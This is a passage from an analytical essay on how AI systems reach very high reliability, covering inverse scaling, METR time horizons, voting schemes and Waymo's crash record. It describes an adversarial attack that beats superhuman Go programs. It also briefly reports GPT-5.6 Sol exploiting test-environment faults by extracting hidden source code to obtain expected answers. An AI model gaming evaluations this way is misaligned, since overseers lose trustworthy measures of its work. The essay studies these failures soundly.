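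The models also kept failing on easy questions. GPT-4 improved on its predecessor mainly on questions of medium or high difficulty, and no LLaMA model reached 60 percent accuracy on even the easiest ones. "Easy" is relative, because people expected an average person to fail a question about the largest city near Toronto 92 percent of the time. But models also failed at simple sums while succeeding at much longer ones. Zhou and colleagues think training data had come to include more difficult examples, and that human feedback had penalised answers that sounded uncertain.

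Their newest model was GPT-4, and they left out reasoning models and models that use tools. The best models' scores on Humanity's First Exam suggest that failures on easy questions have since become much rarer. Models' tendency to answer when they should decline has lasted longer. *AbstentionBench* (2025) found that larger models were no better at declining questions that have no good answer, and that more accurate models were worse at declining questions about events after their training. In *Stop Listening to Me! How Multi-turn Conversations Can Degrade LLM Reliability* (2026), a Llama model with 8 billion parameters appeared to decline more often than one with 70 billion when declining was the right response.

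The way developers score answers could explain this. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and no answer earn nothing, a model always does best by guessing. Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs λ points. With a chance p of being right, answering is worth p − λ(1 − p) points on average, which is above zero only if

p > λ/(1 + λ).

If the penalty for a wrong answer is one point, the model should answer when it is more than 50 percent sure, but if the penalty is ten, it should be more than 91 percent sure. *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) trained models with such penalties and found that the size of the penalty affected when they said they didn't know. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) found that reasoning models could often detect that a question had no answer but answered it anyway, and that a two-stage method made them decline more often without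 harming their reasoning. At least some of these errors therefore come from how models learn to handle uncertainty, which developers can change without making the models larger.

### Failures that an opponent can find

KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go, is far stronger than any human player. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes a way to beat it. An attacking program gets KataGo to form a ring of connected stones, which KataGo wrongly treats as safe, and then captures the ring. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) reports that this worked in 97 percent of games against a 2022 version of KataGo. The attacking program is otherwise so weak that amateurs can beat it. One of the researchers learned the trick and beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

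An average over ordinary games would barely show this weakness. If such rings appeared in one ordinary game in a million and the program lost 97 percent of those games, they would add about 0.0001 percentage points to its overall loss rate. But the program would lose 97 percent of its games against an opponent who could create a ring every time. A program can therefore be extremely reliable in ordinary use and still fail almost every time against someone who looks for its mistakes.

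Tseng and colleagues tested three defences, training a new attacker against each defended program. The table shows how often the attackers won when the program searched 65,536 positions before each move.

| Defence | New attacker's win rate |
|---|---|
| Training on hand-made examples of the attack | 56% |
| Nine rounds of training against new attackers | 42% |
| A different type of neural network | 78% |

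Defending against any fixed attack was easy. After the nine rounds, the program lost only a few percent of games to the attackers it had trained against. But training the next attacker took about a quarter of the computation that had gone into training the program. Most of the new attacks were variations on the ring, which people find about equally easy to handle. For the network they were apparently different problems, so learning to defend against one gave little protection from the next. This is close to the long-tail view, although a person would see only one kind of mistake.

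Thinking longer helped the defended program against some attacks. One attacker won 81 percent of games when the program searched 512 positions per move but 4 percent when it searched 4,096. Tseng and colleagues suspect that the weakness comes from self-play, in which a program trains only against copies of itself and may never meet opponents that exploit the same blind spot. If so, the weakness is a fault of training, though three reasonable attempts to remove it failed.

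### How much better training can correct

Inverse scaling is good evidence that some errors don't come from a missing ability. The larger models have often learned the relevant fact or method, but something else determines the answer, so small changes can fix the mistake. When Wei and colleagues put a single solved example in the prompt, performance no longer fell with model size on any of the four tasks where it had kept falling. Adding written-out reasoning to the example brought PaLM models of every size close to perfect accuracy on the logic problems.

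In *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, Hakim (2026) found that smaller models beat larger ones on 115 of 1,485 problems from standard benchmarks. Asking for short answers raised the larger models' accuracy on these 115 problems from 40 to about 67 percent, while the smaller models lost 3 points. Some of the gain may come from how Hakim selected the problems, since the larger models had done badly on them and almost any change of prompt could have made those models look better. But the selection should also have lowered the smaller models' scores, which barely changed.

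Training can have a similar effect. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) reports that before reinforcement learning, an audio model became much less accurate when it reasoned for longer. After training that rewarded good reasoning as well as right answers, its accuracy rose with longer reasoning, up to a point. Results like these suggest that many cases of inverse scaling come from faults in what developers reward, and that developers could correct these faults without waiting for a larger model.

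When Saxena and colleagues asked their models to reason step by step, the smaller model was still clearly ahead in about a quarter of the 375 cases, and some of the other gaps closed only because the smaller model got worse. The Go programs show that developers can fix every mistake they know about and still leave the underlying weakness in place.

These studies also mostly used tasks on which models fail often, so they don't show how much of the last few percent consists of errors that become more common as models get larger or think longer. Ordinary benchmarks are too small to measure this. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in one kind of error from 0.1 to 0.3 percent of answers, a developer would need to test each model on about 8,000 independent questions and sort the mistakes by kind.

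## What each further nine costs

Some errors do shrink as models grow, but so slowly that nobody would pay to remove them. If the error rate follows a power law with exponent a and has no floor, cutting it tenfold multiplies the resource needed by

10^(1/a).

Raising the exponent only slightly, from 0.2 to 0.25, reduces the resource increase needed for each further nine from 100,000-fold to 10,000-fold. Many of the fitted exponents in earlier sections are uncertain by more than 0.05.

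### How far falling prices help

Computation and models also get cheaper. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. If prices fall by a factor g each year and a developer's budget stays the same, the developer gains

a × log₁₀ g

nines a year. The table shows how long one nine would take at Epoch's rate and at a slower one.

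| Exponent | Cost of each nine | Wait if prices fall 13-fold a year | Wait if prices fall 3.23-fold a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 100 times | 1.8 years | 3.9 years |
| 0.2 | 100,000 times | 4.5 years | 9.8 years |
| 0.1 | 10 billion times | 9 years | 19.6 years |

The slower rate comes from work by Erol and colleagues that *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites. They found that the cost of a correct answer fell 24.5-fold a year on MATH 500, a set of competition problems, but only 3.23-fold on AIME 2024, a harder mathematics exam. Epoch had earlier estimated that the price of a fixed level of performance fell between 10-fold and 1,000-fold a year, depending on the level.

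There are reasons to expect prices to fall more slowly near the top of a test. These estimates track how fast a score gets cheaper after some model has reached it. One way to lower the price is to train a small model on a larger one's output, which can't work for a level of accuracy that no model has reached. Developers also get little credit for the last nines under Erol and colleagues' measure, which divides the cost of an attempt by the chance of success. At the same price per attempt, a model that is right 99.9 percent of the time comes out only about 10 percent cheaper than one that is right 90 percent of the time. And if some of a test's official answers are wrong, the price of a near-perfect score includes the cost of matching those errors.

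The table also mixes the cost of training a model, which a developer pays once, with the cost of running it, which the developer pays on every question. Falling prices for a given score mainly reflect running costs, while most of the exponents in earlier sections describe model size and training data. The waits in the table are therefore rough, but they show that an exponent near 0.5 leaves the next nine within reach, while one near 0.1 leaves it many years away even if prices keep falling quickly.

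### Measuring progress in hours of human work

*Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures progress by the length of the tasks a model can complete. To set each task's length, METR pays skilled people to do software, machine-learning and cybersecurity tasks and averages the times of those who succeed. It then runs an AI agent six times on each task and fits a logistic curve relating the agent's success rate to task length. The 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts a 50 percent success rate, and the 80 percent horizon is the length at which it predicts 80 percent. Both horizons are measured in human working time, and the agent usually finishes several times faster.

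OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, had a 50 percent horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes on METR's curve, meaning it had even odds of completing a job that takes a person that long. Its 80 percent horizon was 25 minutes, less than a fifth as long, according to figures posted by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*.

Horizons have grown exponentially, and the pace has picked up. METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), found that the 50 percent horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. In January, METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2023 at 130.8 days, or about 4.3 months. METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026), adds that capabilities are also getting harder to measure. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) gives the new doubling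 time as roughly 3.6 months and reports that models such as GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

The newest horizons are less certain than the older ones. METR warned in May that its previous set of tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The new set includes longer tasks, but Faisal notes that most of its human completion times are estimates.

### The half-life model

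A horizon at 50 percent is of limited use to someone who needs 99 percent. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, suggested a simple way to get from one to the other. Suppose that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human work that a task contains. Its success rate then halves with every additional stretch of a fixed length, as the number of atoms in a radioactive sample does. If T is the 50 percent horizon, the chance of completing a task of length t is

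success = 2^(−t/T).

Setting the success rate to 99 percent and solving for t gives T/69. For a T of 40 hours, about a working week, the model gives these horizons:

| Success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | Horizon if T is 40 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 40 hours |
| 80% | 1/3.1 | 13 hours |
| 90% | 1/6.6 | 6 hours |
| 99% | 1/69 | 35 minutes |
| 99.9% | 1/693 | 3.5 minutes |

Long tasks usually consist of many steps, any of which can go wrong, and a natural first guess is that each step is equally likely to fail. *The Last One Percent* (George, 2026) gives an example from HealthAdminBench, a Stanford test of administrative work in healthcare. One leading model completed 82.8 percent of the subtasks but only 26.7 percent of the whole workflows. Seven independent subtasks, each with an 82.8 percent chance of success, would all succeed about 26.7 percent of the time. If workflows behaved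 like this, completing 99 percent of them would take 99.86 percent accuracy on each subtask.

The half-life model also lets us estimate how long each further nine takes. For tasks much shorter than the horizon, the error rate is about 0.69 × t/T, where t is the task's length and T is the horizon, so each doubling of the horizon halves the errors on a given task. Adding a nine means cutting errors tenfold, which takes 3.3 doublings, or about 12 months at the November pace and 14 months at the January pace. At a steady pace, each nine takes as long as the one before, much as Karpathy thinks each takes the same amount of work. But developers spent more and more on training while the horizon was doubling, so nines that take the same time don't necessarily cost the same.

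### Does the failure rate stay constant?

METR's figures fit the half-life model poorly. The model predicts that the 80 percent horizon is about a third of the 50 percent horizon, but METR's original paper found that it was roughly a fifth, and for GPT-5 it was even less. Agents fail more often on short tasks than a constant failure rate implies.

Hamilton (2026) reanalysed METR's data with a Weibull curve, which engineers and doctors use when the risk of failure changes over time. It adds one number, k, to Ord's formula:

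success = 2^(−(t/T)^k).

When k is 1, this is the half-life model. When k is below 1, the failure rate falls as a task goes on. Hamilton found a k below 1 for every model, mostly between 0.6 and 0.9 for the best ones, and about 0.37 for people. Larger models had lower failure rates overall but no consistent difference in k. Ord dropped the constant failure rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* because of these results.

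This makes each nine harder to reach. Under the Weibull curve, the error rate on a short task falls as a power law in the horizon, with exponent k. By the formula at the start of this section, with k in place of a, each nine requires the horizon to grow by a factor of 10^(1/k). If k is 0.6, the horizon must grow 46-fold, or 5.5 doublings, which would take about 20 months at the November pace. An agent with that k and a 50 percent horizon of 40 hours would have a 99 percent horizon of 2 minutes, compared with 35 minutes if k were 1.

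METR's logistic curve and the Weibull curve fit the data about equally well. Hamilton compared them on 14 language models, and each fitted seven of the models better. The next table extends both curves from GPT-5's two published horizons, and the half-life model from the first horizon only.

| Curve | 99% horizon | 99.9% horizon | Months per nine, if horizons double every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|---|
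| Half-life | 2 minutes | 12 seconds | 12 |
| METR's logistic | 29 seconds | 1.7 seconds | 15 |
| Weibull | 14 seconds | 0.4 seconds | 18 |

Hardly anyone gives an agent a task that would take a person half a second, so the lower figures are a sign that the curves extend far beyond the data. The curves can also disagree more than the table suggests, because the table makes two of them agree at 80 percent. Ord writes that when each curve is fitted to all the tasks without that constraint, the Weibull's 99 percent horizon is a twentieth of the logistic's. He slightly prefers the Weibull because he finds it more plausible before considering the data, but he considers horizons at 99 percent "deeply uncertain".

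Hamilton thinks a low k may mean that people are better at correcting their errors as they go, but the data can't show this. METR records whether an attempt succeeded, and the curve compares short tasks with different, longer ones, so the curve doesn't show when an agent went wrong. A falling failure rate can also come from mixing tasks that suit an agent with tasks that don't. Even if the risk per minute is constant within every task, the agent soon fails on most of the unsuitable ones, and the success rate on the rest declines more slowly. In work by Schaeffer and colleagues, the same kind of averaging turned exponential curves for single problems into a power law.

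METR's repeated runs suggest that tasks do differ in this way. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded in all six runs on about a third, failed all six on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had a 50 percent chance of success on every attempt, it would have succeeded in all six runs on only 1.6 percent of the tasks. Most of the failures behind its 50 percent horizon therefore came from tasks it failed every time, so an agent's half-life partly measures which tasks it can do.

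Task length may also be an uneven measure of difficulty. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) analysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a human takes. He found that difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so it is much easier for a model to get from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks than from 30-minute tasks to 5-hour ones. A small gain in reliability could therefore move a model's 99 percent horizon from a couple of minutes to half an hour.

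The effect of task length also depends on the type of work. *Beyond pass@1* (Khanal, Tao and Zhou, 2026) tested ten open models on 396 tasks that take humans from under 5 minutes to over 2 hours, and gave partial credit for finished subtasks. The average score fell from 0.90 on the shortest software tasks to 0.44 on the longest, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 on document processing. Partial credit can hide a steeper fall in complete successes, because one failed subtask makes the whole task a failure but lowers the score only partly. Still, a contrast this large makes it unlikely that one failure rate per minute applies to all kinds of work.

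### How thin the data are at high success rates

METR doesn't publish a 99 percent horizon. Measuring one would take many more tasks, including very short ones, for which reliable human times are hard to get. A few broken tasks could also change the result. METR expects horizons at higher success rates to grow at a similar pace, because the 50 and 80 percent horizons have done so. That is a reasonable guess, but the current length of the 99 percent horizon is still unknown.

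Hamilton estimates that distinguishing his curve from METR's at very low failure rates would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks, ideally independent. In a March note, METR (2026) describes a set of about 230 tasks from about 80 families, and tasks in the same family are unlikely to be fully independent. METR also suggests that better modelling might lengthen the 80 percent horizons by around 20 percent, though anything from no change to a 50 percent increase is hard to rule out.

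Success rates depend on what counts as a success. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model often exploited faults in the test environment, such as by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. Its horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and counted these exploits. The problem is worse at a 99 percent standard, because misjudging one run in a hundred creates an error as large as the entire failure rate the standard allows.

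The doubling time of METR's time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) allowed for errors in the human completion times and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent in every version of the analysis. The horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which equals a little over four months of progress at the November pace. The doubling time could also be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to more skilled people, a possible bias that remains untested.

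A much larger gap may separate these tasks from ordinary work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) used internal data that OpenAI and Google published about their employees' use of AI. Faisal reports that, at an 80 percent success rate, Naam found horizons of about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after an adjustment, and nine minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. If the horizon on real work doubled every 3.6 months, closing those gaps would take about a year and a half, but Naam thinks it is growing much more slowly.

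Naam's comparison uses horizons predicted from an index of general capability, not horizons METR measured for the same models. Real work may also include requests that nobody could fulfil. If 15 percent of an employee's tasks were impossible, an agent would have to complete 94 percent of the others to reach 80 percent overall, and its 80 percent horizon would look very short. Benchmarks with flawed questions have the same problem. Impossible tasks could explain part of the 33-fold gap, though the published figures don't show how much.

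### What voting buys

Where errors are intermittent, voting among repeated attempts can be a far cheaper way to add nines than making the model better. If a model has an independent 5 percent chance of error on every attempt, a majority of three attempts is wrong only when at least two are wrong:

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ = 0.73 percent.

A majority vote of five answers is wrong 0.12 percent of the time, a 43-fold reduction for five times the compute at run time. Under a power law with an exponent of 0.5, the same reduction would take nearly 1,900 times the resource. The gain from voting is smaller when some errors are persistent. In the last column of this table, the model always fails 1 percent of the questions and makes independent errors on the rest, with the same 5 percent error rate overall.

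| Attempts per question | Error if all errors are independent | Error if one percentage point is persistent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 3 | 0.73% | 1.47% |
| 5 | 0.12% | 1.06% |
| 7 | 0.02% | 1.01% |

In the last column, the first two extra attempts remove most of the errors that voting can remove, and attempts after the fifth remove very few more. Voting can also add errors. If a model gets a question wrong 60 percent of the time, always with the same wrong answer, a majority of five attempts is wrong 68 percent of the time. Voting also requires answers that a program can compare, such as sums, so it doesn't suit reports, because five versions of a report will all be different.

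### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) shows how far voting can go under good conditions. Meyerson and colleagues used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution has 1,048,575 moves. A model that answered once per move would need an error rate below one in a million to have even a 50 percent chance of finishing without a mistake.

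Their system, MAKER, gave each move to separate runs of a language model and collected votes until one answer was three ahead. If a model picks the right move with probability p and always makes the same mistake otherwise, the chance that the wrong move gets k votes ahead first is

1/(1 + (p/(1 − p))ᵏ).

For a model that is right 99 percent of the time, a lead of three votes leaves about one error per million moves, and the chance of a perfect run is 34 percent. A lead of four leaves about one error per hundred million moves and raises that chance to 99 percent. The larger lead adds two nines of reliability per move and takes about a third more computation. The computation stays manageable because the error rate falls exponentially as the lead grows.

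MAKER completed the whole puzzle without an error. After the first three rounds of voting, which accounted for most of the cost, the number of undecided moves fell exponentially, as the theory predicts for independent errors. But a few moves took many more rounds, which suggests that the model's errors on them were correlated. To reduce correlated errors, the system discarded answers with warning signs, such as excessive length or the wrong format. If the model had clearly preferred a wrong move at even a few points, voting would probably have selected those moves and ruined the run.

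The puzzle suits this method unusually well. The right move follows from a simple rule, the current position can be described in a line of text, and the programmers know in advance where each step begins and ends. METR, by contrast, excludes work that people can easily split into independent pieces. It gives debugging a complex system as a typical long task, because each fix reveals problems that only make sense in light of earlier ones. A developer would have to work out the steps of such a task before using voting on them.

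### When different models make the same mistake

If one model keeps making the same errors, a developer could run several different models and take the majority answer. This works only if the models fail on different questions. Suppose three models are each wrong on 5 percent of questions. If their errors are independent, at least two are wrong on 0.73 percent of questions. But if each pair fails together on 2 percent of questions, and all three fail together on 1 percent, at least two are wrong on 4 percent. Taking the majority answer then removes only a fifth of the errors, at three times the cost.

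Real models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared more than 350 models and found that, on one set of tests, two models chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time when both were wrong. Two models choosing at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. Models from the same company or with the same design shared more errors, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their companies and designs differed.

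Wrong answer keys may explain some of this agreement, as well as some of the overlap between model series in Zhao and colleagues' picture tests. Easy errors also disappear first, so good models are left failing on the same hard or misleading questions. How hard it is for a developer to reach the next nine therefore depends on finding a second opinion that fails on different questions. If no other model can provide one, a calculator, a database or a person could.

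## What self-driving cars have shown so far

A person can already advise a driverless taxi when its software can't determine what to do. Driving also provides the longest public record of learned systems moving from impressive demonstrations to low error rates. A truck from Carnegie Mellon University drove itself on roads in 1986, and Karpathy had his perfect ride around 2014. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, began removing the safety drivers from its cars in 2020. By early 2023 the cars had driven a million miles with nobody at the wheel, and Waymo (2023) counted two collisions of the kind a human driver would typically have reported to the police over that distance. Weekly rides then grew from 10,000 in May 2023 to 250,000 in April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*.

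Other companies gave up, including Uber, which sold its self-driving division, and General Motors, which closed its Cruise robotaxi service in December 2024. Waymo's record therefore shows how much a successful project can reduce errors, but it is weak evidence of how often such projects succeed.

### Crash rates against human drivers

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. On its safety site, the company compares its crashes per million miles with those of human drivers in the five urban areas where it has driven most.

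| Outcome of the crash | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone seriously injured or killed | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |
| An airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Anyone reported injured | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |

An 82 percent reduction is about 0.75 nines and a 95 percent reduction is about 1.3, so on these measures Waymo's cars are roughly one nine better than the people driving around them.

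Waymo's figures come from the crash reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car-safety regulator. The human figures come from police records and state estimates of miles driven, which Waymo adjusts to match the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. Both sets of figures include crashes that were someone else's fault and exclude freeway driving. NHTSA estimates that 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported to police, so Waymo raises the human injury rate to account for them. Without that correction, the reduction in injury crashes would be about 74 percent instead of 82 percent.

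The percentages imply that the figure for serious injuries is based on about three Waymo crashes, where human drivers would have had about 58. With so few crashes, the true reduction could be anywhere from about 85 to 99 percent. Waymo also waits for a police report before it counts a crash as serious, so the count may rise. It gives no separate rate for deaths because it hasn't driven enough miles for a meaningful comparison. By the 3/n rule, even 271 million miles without a particular kind of crash would show only that it happens less than once in 90 million miles.

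The human drivers in the comparison include drunk and distracted ones, and many drive older cars. The age of the cars seems to matter little. Waymo cites a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, in which its injury claims were 92 percent below those of all drivers and 90 percent below those of people driving recent models. Sober, attentive drivers would be harder to beat, but Waymo says nobody knows how many miles they drive.

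*Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), counts only crashes that its researchers judged a human driver would probably have had to report to the police, since companies must report even tiny bumps. Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's rate of these crashes was 68 percent below that of human drivers. IIHS isn't completely independent of Waymo, which quotes the institute's research chief among its safety research partners. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, a peer-reviewed study by Kusano, Scanlon and other Waymo researchers, covered 56.7 million miles, and eWeek gives its reduction in serious injuries as 85 percent. The estimates differ in what they count, but Waymo does much better than human drivers in all of them.

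Tesla's progress is harder to measure. IIHS could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because it had no mileage data for the other companies. Most people who use Tesla's self-driving software must also watch the road and be ready to take over, so their crash records reflect both the driver and the software. The remaining estimate is Karpathy's guess of two or three nines in five years, which nobody can check against figures like Waymo's.

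### Whether the crash rate is still falling

When Waymo launched its safety site in September 2024, its cars in Phoenix and San Francisco had 0.82 injury crashes and 0.23 airbag crashes per million miles, according to Highways News' *Waymo publishes data suggesting its robotaxis are almost four times safer*. The latest figures for the two areas combined are about 0.61 injury crashes, a quarter fewer, and 0.31 airbag crashes, a third more. The early airbag rate came from far fewer miles and may have been low by chance. Waymo (2025) also lists several changes of method in its release notes, including a broader definition of injury from October 2024, so the real fall in injury crashes may be larger.

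Waymo's advantage over human drivers has hardly changed recently. At about 170 million miles, Waymo reported 82 percent fewer injury crashes and 83 percent fewer airbag crashes. Both figures are now 82 percent. These are averages over all miles to date, so if the human comparison stayed the same, the newest 100 million miles had about 82 percent fewer injury crashes and 80 percent fewer airbag crashes. The reduction in serious injuries grew from 92 to 95 percent, but three crashes are too few to establish a trend.

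This plateau may come more from the measure than from the driving. Better software in a car can do only so much to prevent another vehicle from hitting it from behind. Front-to-rear collisions make up 48 percent of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with 17 percent of those expected from human drivers. Waymo has cut injury crashes at intersections by 96 percent but front-to-rear ones by only 48 percent. The published totals don't show how often the Waymo car was in front and how often it was behind. If other drivers caused most of these collisions, they limit how low Waymo's crash rate can go, much as wrong answer keys limit how low a model's error rate can go on a benchmark.

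### Waymo's test of scaling

We can't tell from the crash record how much larger models helped, because Waymo combines the miles from all its software releases. Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues tested scaling directly at Waymo in *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning* (2025). They trained 84 networks, with 0.9 to 118 million parameters, on about 450,000 hours of human driving. Each network received five seconds of data on the positions and speeds of nearby road users, plus the road layout and traffic lights. It then predicted how eight road users would move over the next 11 seconds, one small movement at a time, much as a language model produces one word at a time.

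The paper's two main exponents describe how best to divide a growing budget of computation, C, between model size and training examples, not how fast errors fall. The best model size grew as C^0.63 and the best number of examples as C^0.44, so a developer with ten times the computation should use a model about 4.3 times as large and about 2.8 times as many examples.

With the same amount of computation, the best driving model was about 50 times smaller than the best language model and needed much more data for its size. Baniodeh and colleagues suspect that this is because most driving is uneventful, so a model needs a lot of it to learn the less common situations. This problem is close to the curse of rarity, and they found that models could partly get around it by learning from the movements of other vehicles. Ten miles of watching others were as useful as two to three miles of driving by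 the car itself.

The prediction loss fell steadily as computation grew, but a power law with a floor fitted it much better than one without. The researchers don't know whether the floor is real. They mainly suspect the limited dataset, overlap between training examples, and the simplified description of each scene, all of which a developer could change.

Better prediction doesn't guarantee better driving, so the researchers also put the models in control of simulated cars. Each model received a route and drove 30-second scenes, choosing a new action ten times a second. A run failed if the car caused a collision, or if it travelled much farther or much less far than the human driver had. Failures fell as computation grew, along a similar curve that also had a floor. Earlier studies had often found that better predictors did not drive better, but those studies compared models of different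 designs, while these models differed only in scale.

This is good evidence that scaling improves driving, but weak evidence about the last errors. The failure count mixes collisions with harmless differences in pace, and the team chose interesting scenes to test. The training budgets spanned little more than a hundredfold range, which Baniodeh and colleagues consider too narrow to establish that driving failures follow a power law. Failures in these simulated scenes were also far more common than crashes are on real roads, so the curve can't be used to estimate a real crash rate.

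### School buses

Karpathy listed signs on school buses among the special cases in his 2020 talk, so the industry had known about them for years. In October 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation after a Waymo car in Georgia didn't stop properly for a bus with flashing red lights. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that Waymo found a software fault that could make a car slow or stop for a bus and then drive on. Waymo updated the software on 17 November and believed that its cars now handled buses better than people do. The Austin school district then reported five more incidents from that month.

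The district also wanted Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were traveling to and from school. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA, Topka (2025) asked the company whether it would comply. Doing so would not have required any improvement to the software.

In January 2026, a self-driving car passed a stopped school bus even though it had detected that the vehicle might be one. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by US accident investigators, describes how the car stopped and queried a remote worker about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The worker's check was meant to catch the car's mistakes, but the worker wrongly answered "No", which led the car to drive past while children were boarding. Five human drivers also passed the bus.

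In November 2026, NHTSA began examining whether the update had worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the repair, and that schools had recorded 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*, adds Waymo's reply that it has had no school-bus citation since March. An error rate can't be calculated from these numbers without a count of the stopped buses the cars met. But the case shows that a repair aimed at a known, rare situation can fail to remove the problem at the first attempt.

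### A power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars can treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, and they crossed more than 7,000 of them that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). But sometimes a car first asks a remote worker to confirm that it should go. By about 5 pm, requests were arriving faster than the usual staff could answer them, and cars waited at intersections for a reply. Waymo (2026) told California regulators that its fleet made 1,593 stops of two minutes or longer in the affected area, though not all of them were due to dark signals. Waymo suspended the service just before 6 pm.

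Suppose that each of a thousand cars needs one minute of remote help every ten hours. On average, fewer than two workers will be busy. If a power cut makes every car need a minute of help every ten minutes, the company needs a hundred workers. A low rate of error or uncertainty is therefore much less reassuring when the same event affects the whole fleet at once.

The delays also affected the emergency services. San Francisco dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and once waited 53 minutes, according to KTVU's *Waymo faces scrutiny in San Francisco over past failures*, and the city reported three events in which the cars directly affected the fire department's work. Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure", not a software failure in the cars. An analysis at Stanford's Center for Internet and Society noted that some robotaxis were blocking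 others, a problem that is hard to solve if the company handles each car separately.

Waymo's fix was more general than the one for school buses. The company can now mark an area as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces their requests for help. A sudden rise in requests also sets off an alert. These changes should help in any power cut but may not help much in other emergencies. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Koopman argued that regulators should now demand proof that the cars can handle an earthquake.

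### Floods and closed freeways

Waymo dealt with two other failures by limiting where its cars could go. In April 2026, an empty car in San Antonio detected floodwater that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove in anyway. Waymo then stopped its cars from driving in conditions with a higher risk of floods on faster roads (NHTSA, 2026), and was still working on further software safeguards, according to Transport Topics. In June, Waymo recalled 3,871 vehicles because the software might let them enter closed construction zones on freeways and continue at speed. Some had driven past ramp closure signs, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones*. Waymo temporarily limited where the cars could drive while it developed a remedy (NHTSA, 2026).

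Limits like these can cut errors immediately by making the task smaller. They're sensible for a taxi company, but they aren't evidence that the system has gotten better at handling floods.

Waymo's crash rates would show few of these errors, because passing a school bus or blocking a fire engine usually causes no collision, and the comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways. A system can have a low, well-measured rate of one kind of error while regulators are still finding other kinds.

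### How much carries over to language models

Waymo's record is strong evidence against the idea that a long tail of unusual situations must keep a learned system below human reliability. It is much weaker evidence that scaling alone is enough to reach that reliability. Waymo's cars also have detailed maps, several kinds of sensor, a limited service area and remote workers to ask for help, and Waymo says those workers are part of why it can expand safely. All of these changed or grew along with the models, so the crash record doesn't show how much each contributed. The simulations isolate the effect of scale, but only for small models and at much higher failure rates than those on the road.

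Language models face a wider range of tasks than self-driving taxis. Waymo can map a city before it opens there, but a company that sells a general assistant can't list everything its customers will ask. Its models may therefore encounter more situations that nobody prepared them for. But a coding agent can often run its program, detect a failure and try again, while a car gets only one attempt at each intersection. Mistakes that a program can detect and undo should be much easier to correct in software than on the road.

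That advantage disappears when an agent does something irreversible, such as sending a payment or deleting a database. The agent can still compare several plans before acting, as Waymo's models do in simulation, where they generate 128 possible paths before each move. Baniodeh and colleagues found that sampling more paths improved predictions with diminishing returns, and that beyond a certain point, using a larger model improved them more for the same amount of computation.

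An agent can also stop and wait for human help, which usually does less harm than a car stopping in an intersection. But thousands of copies of one model have the same weakness as Waymo's fleet. If a website changes its layout or a popular service goes down, many agents may get stuck at once, and the company's staff who help them will have far too many requests to answer.
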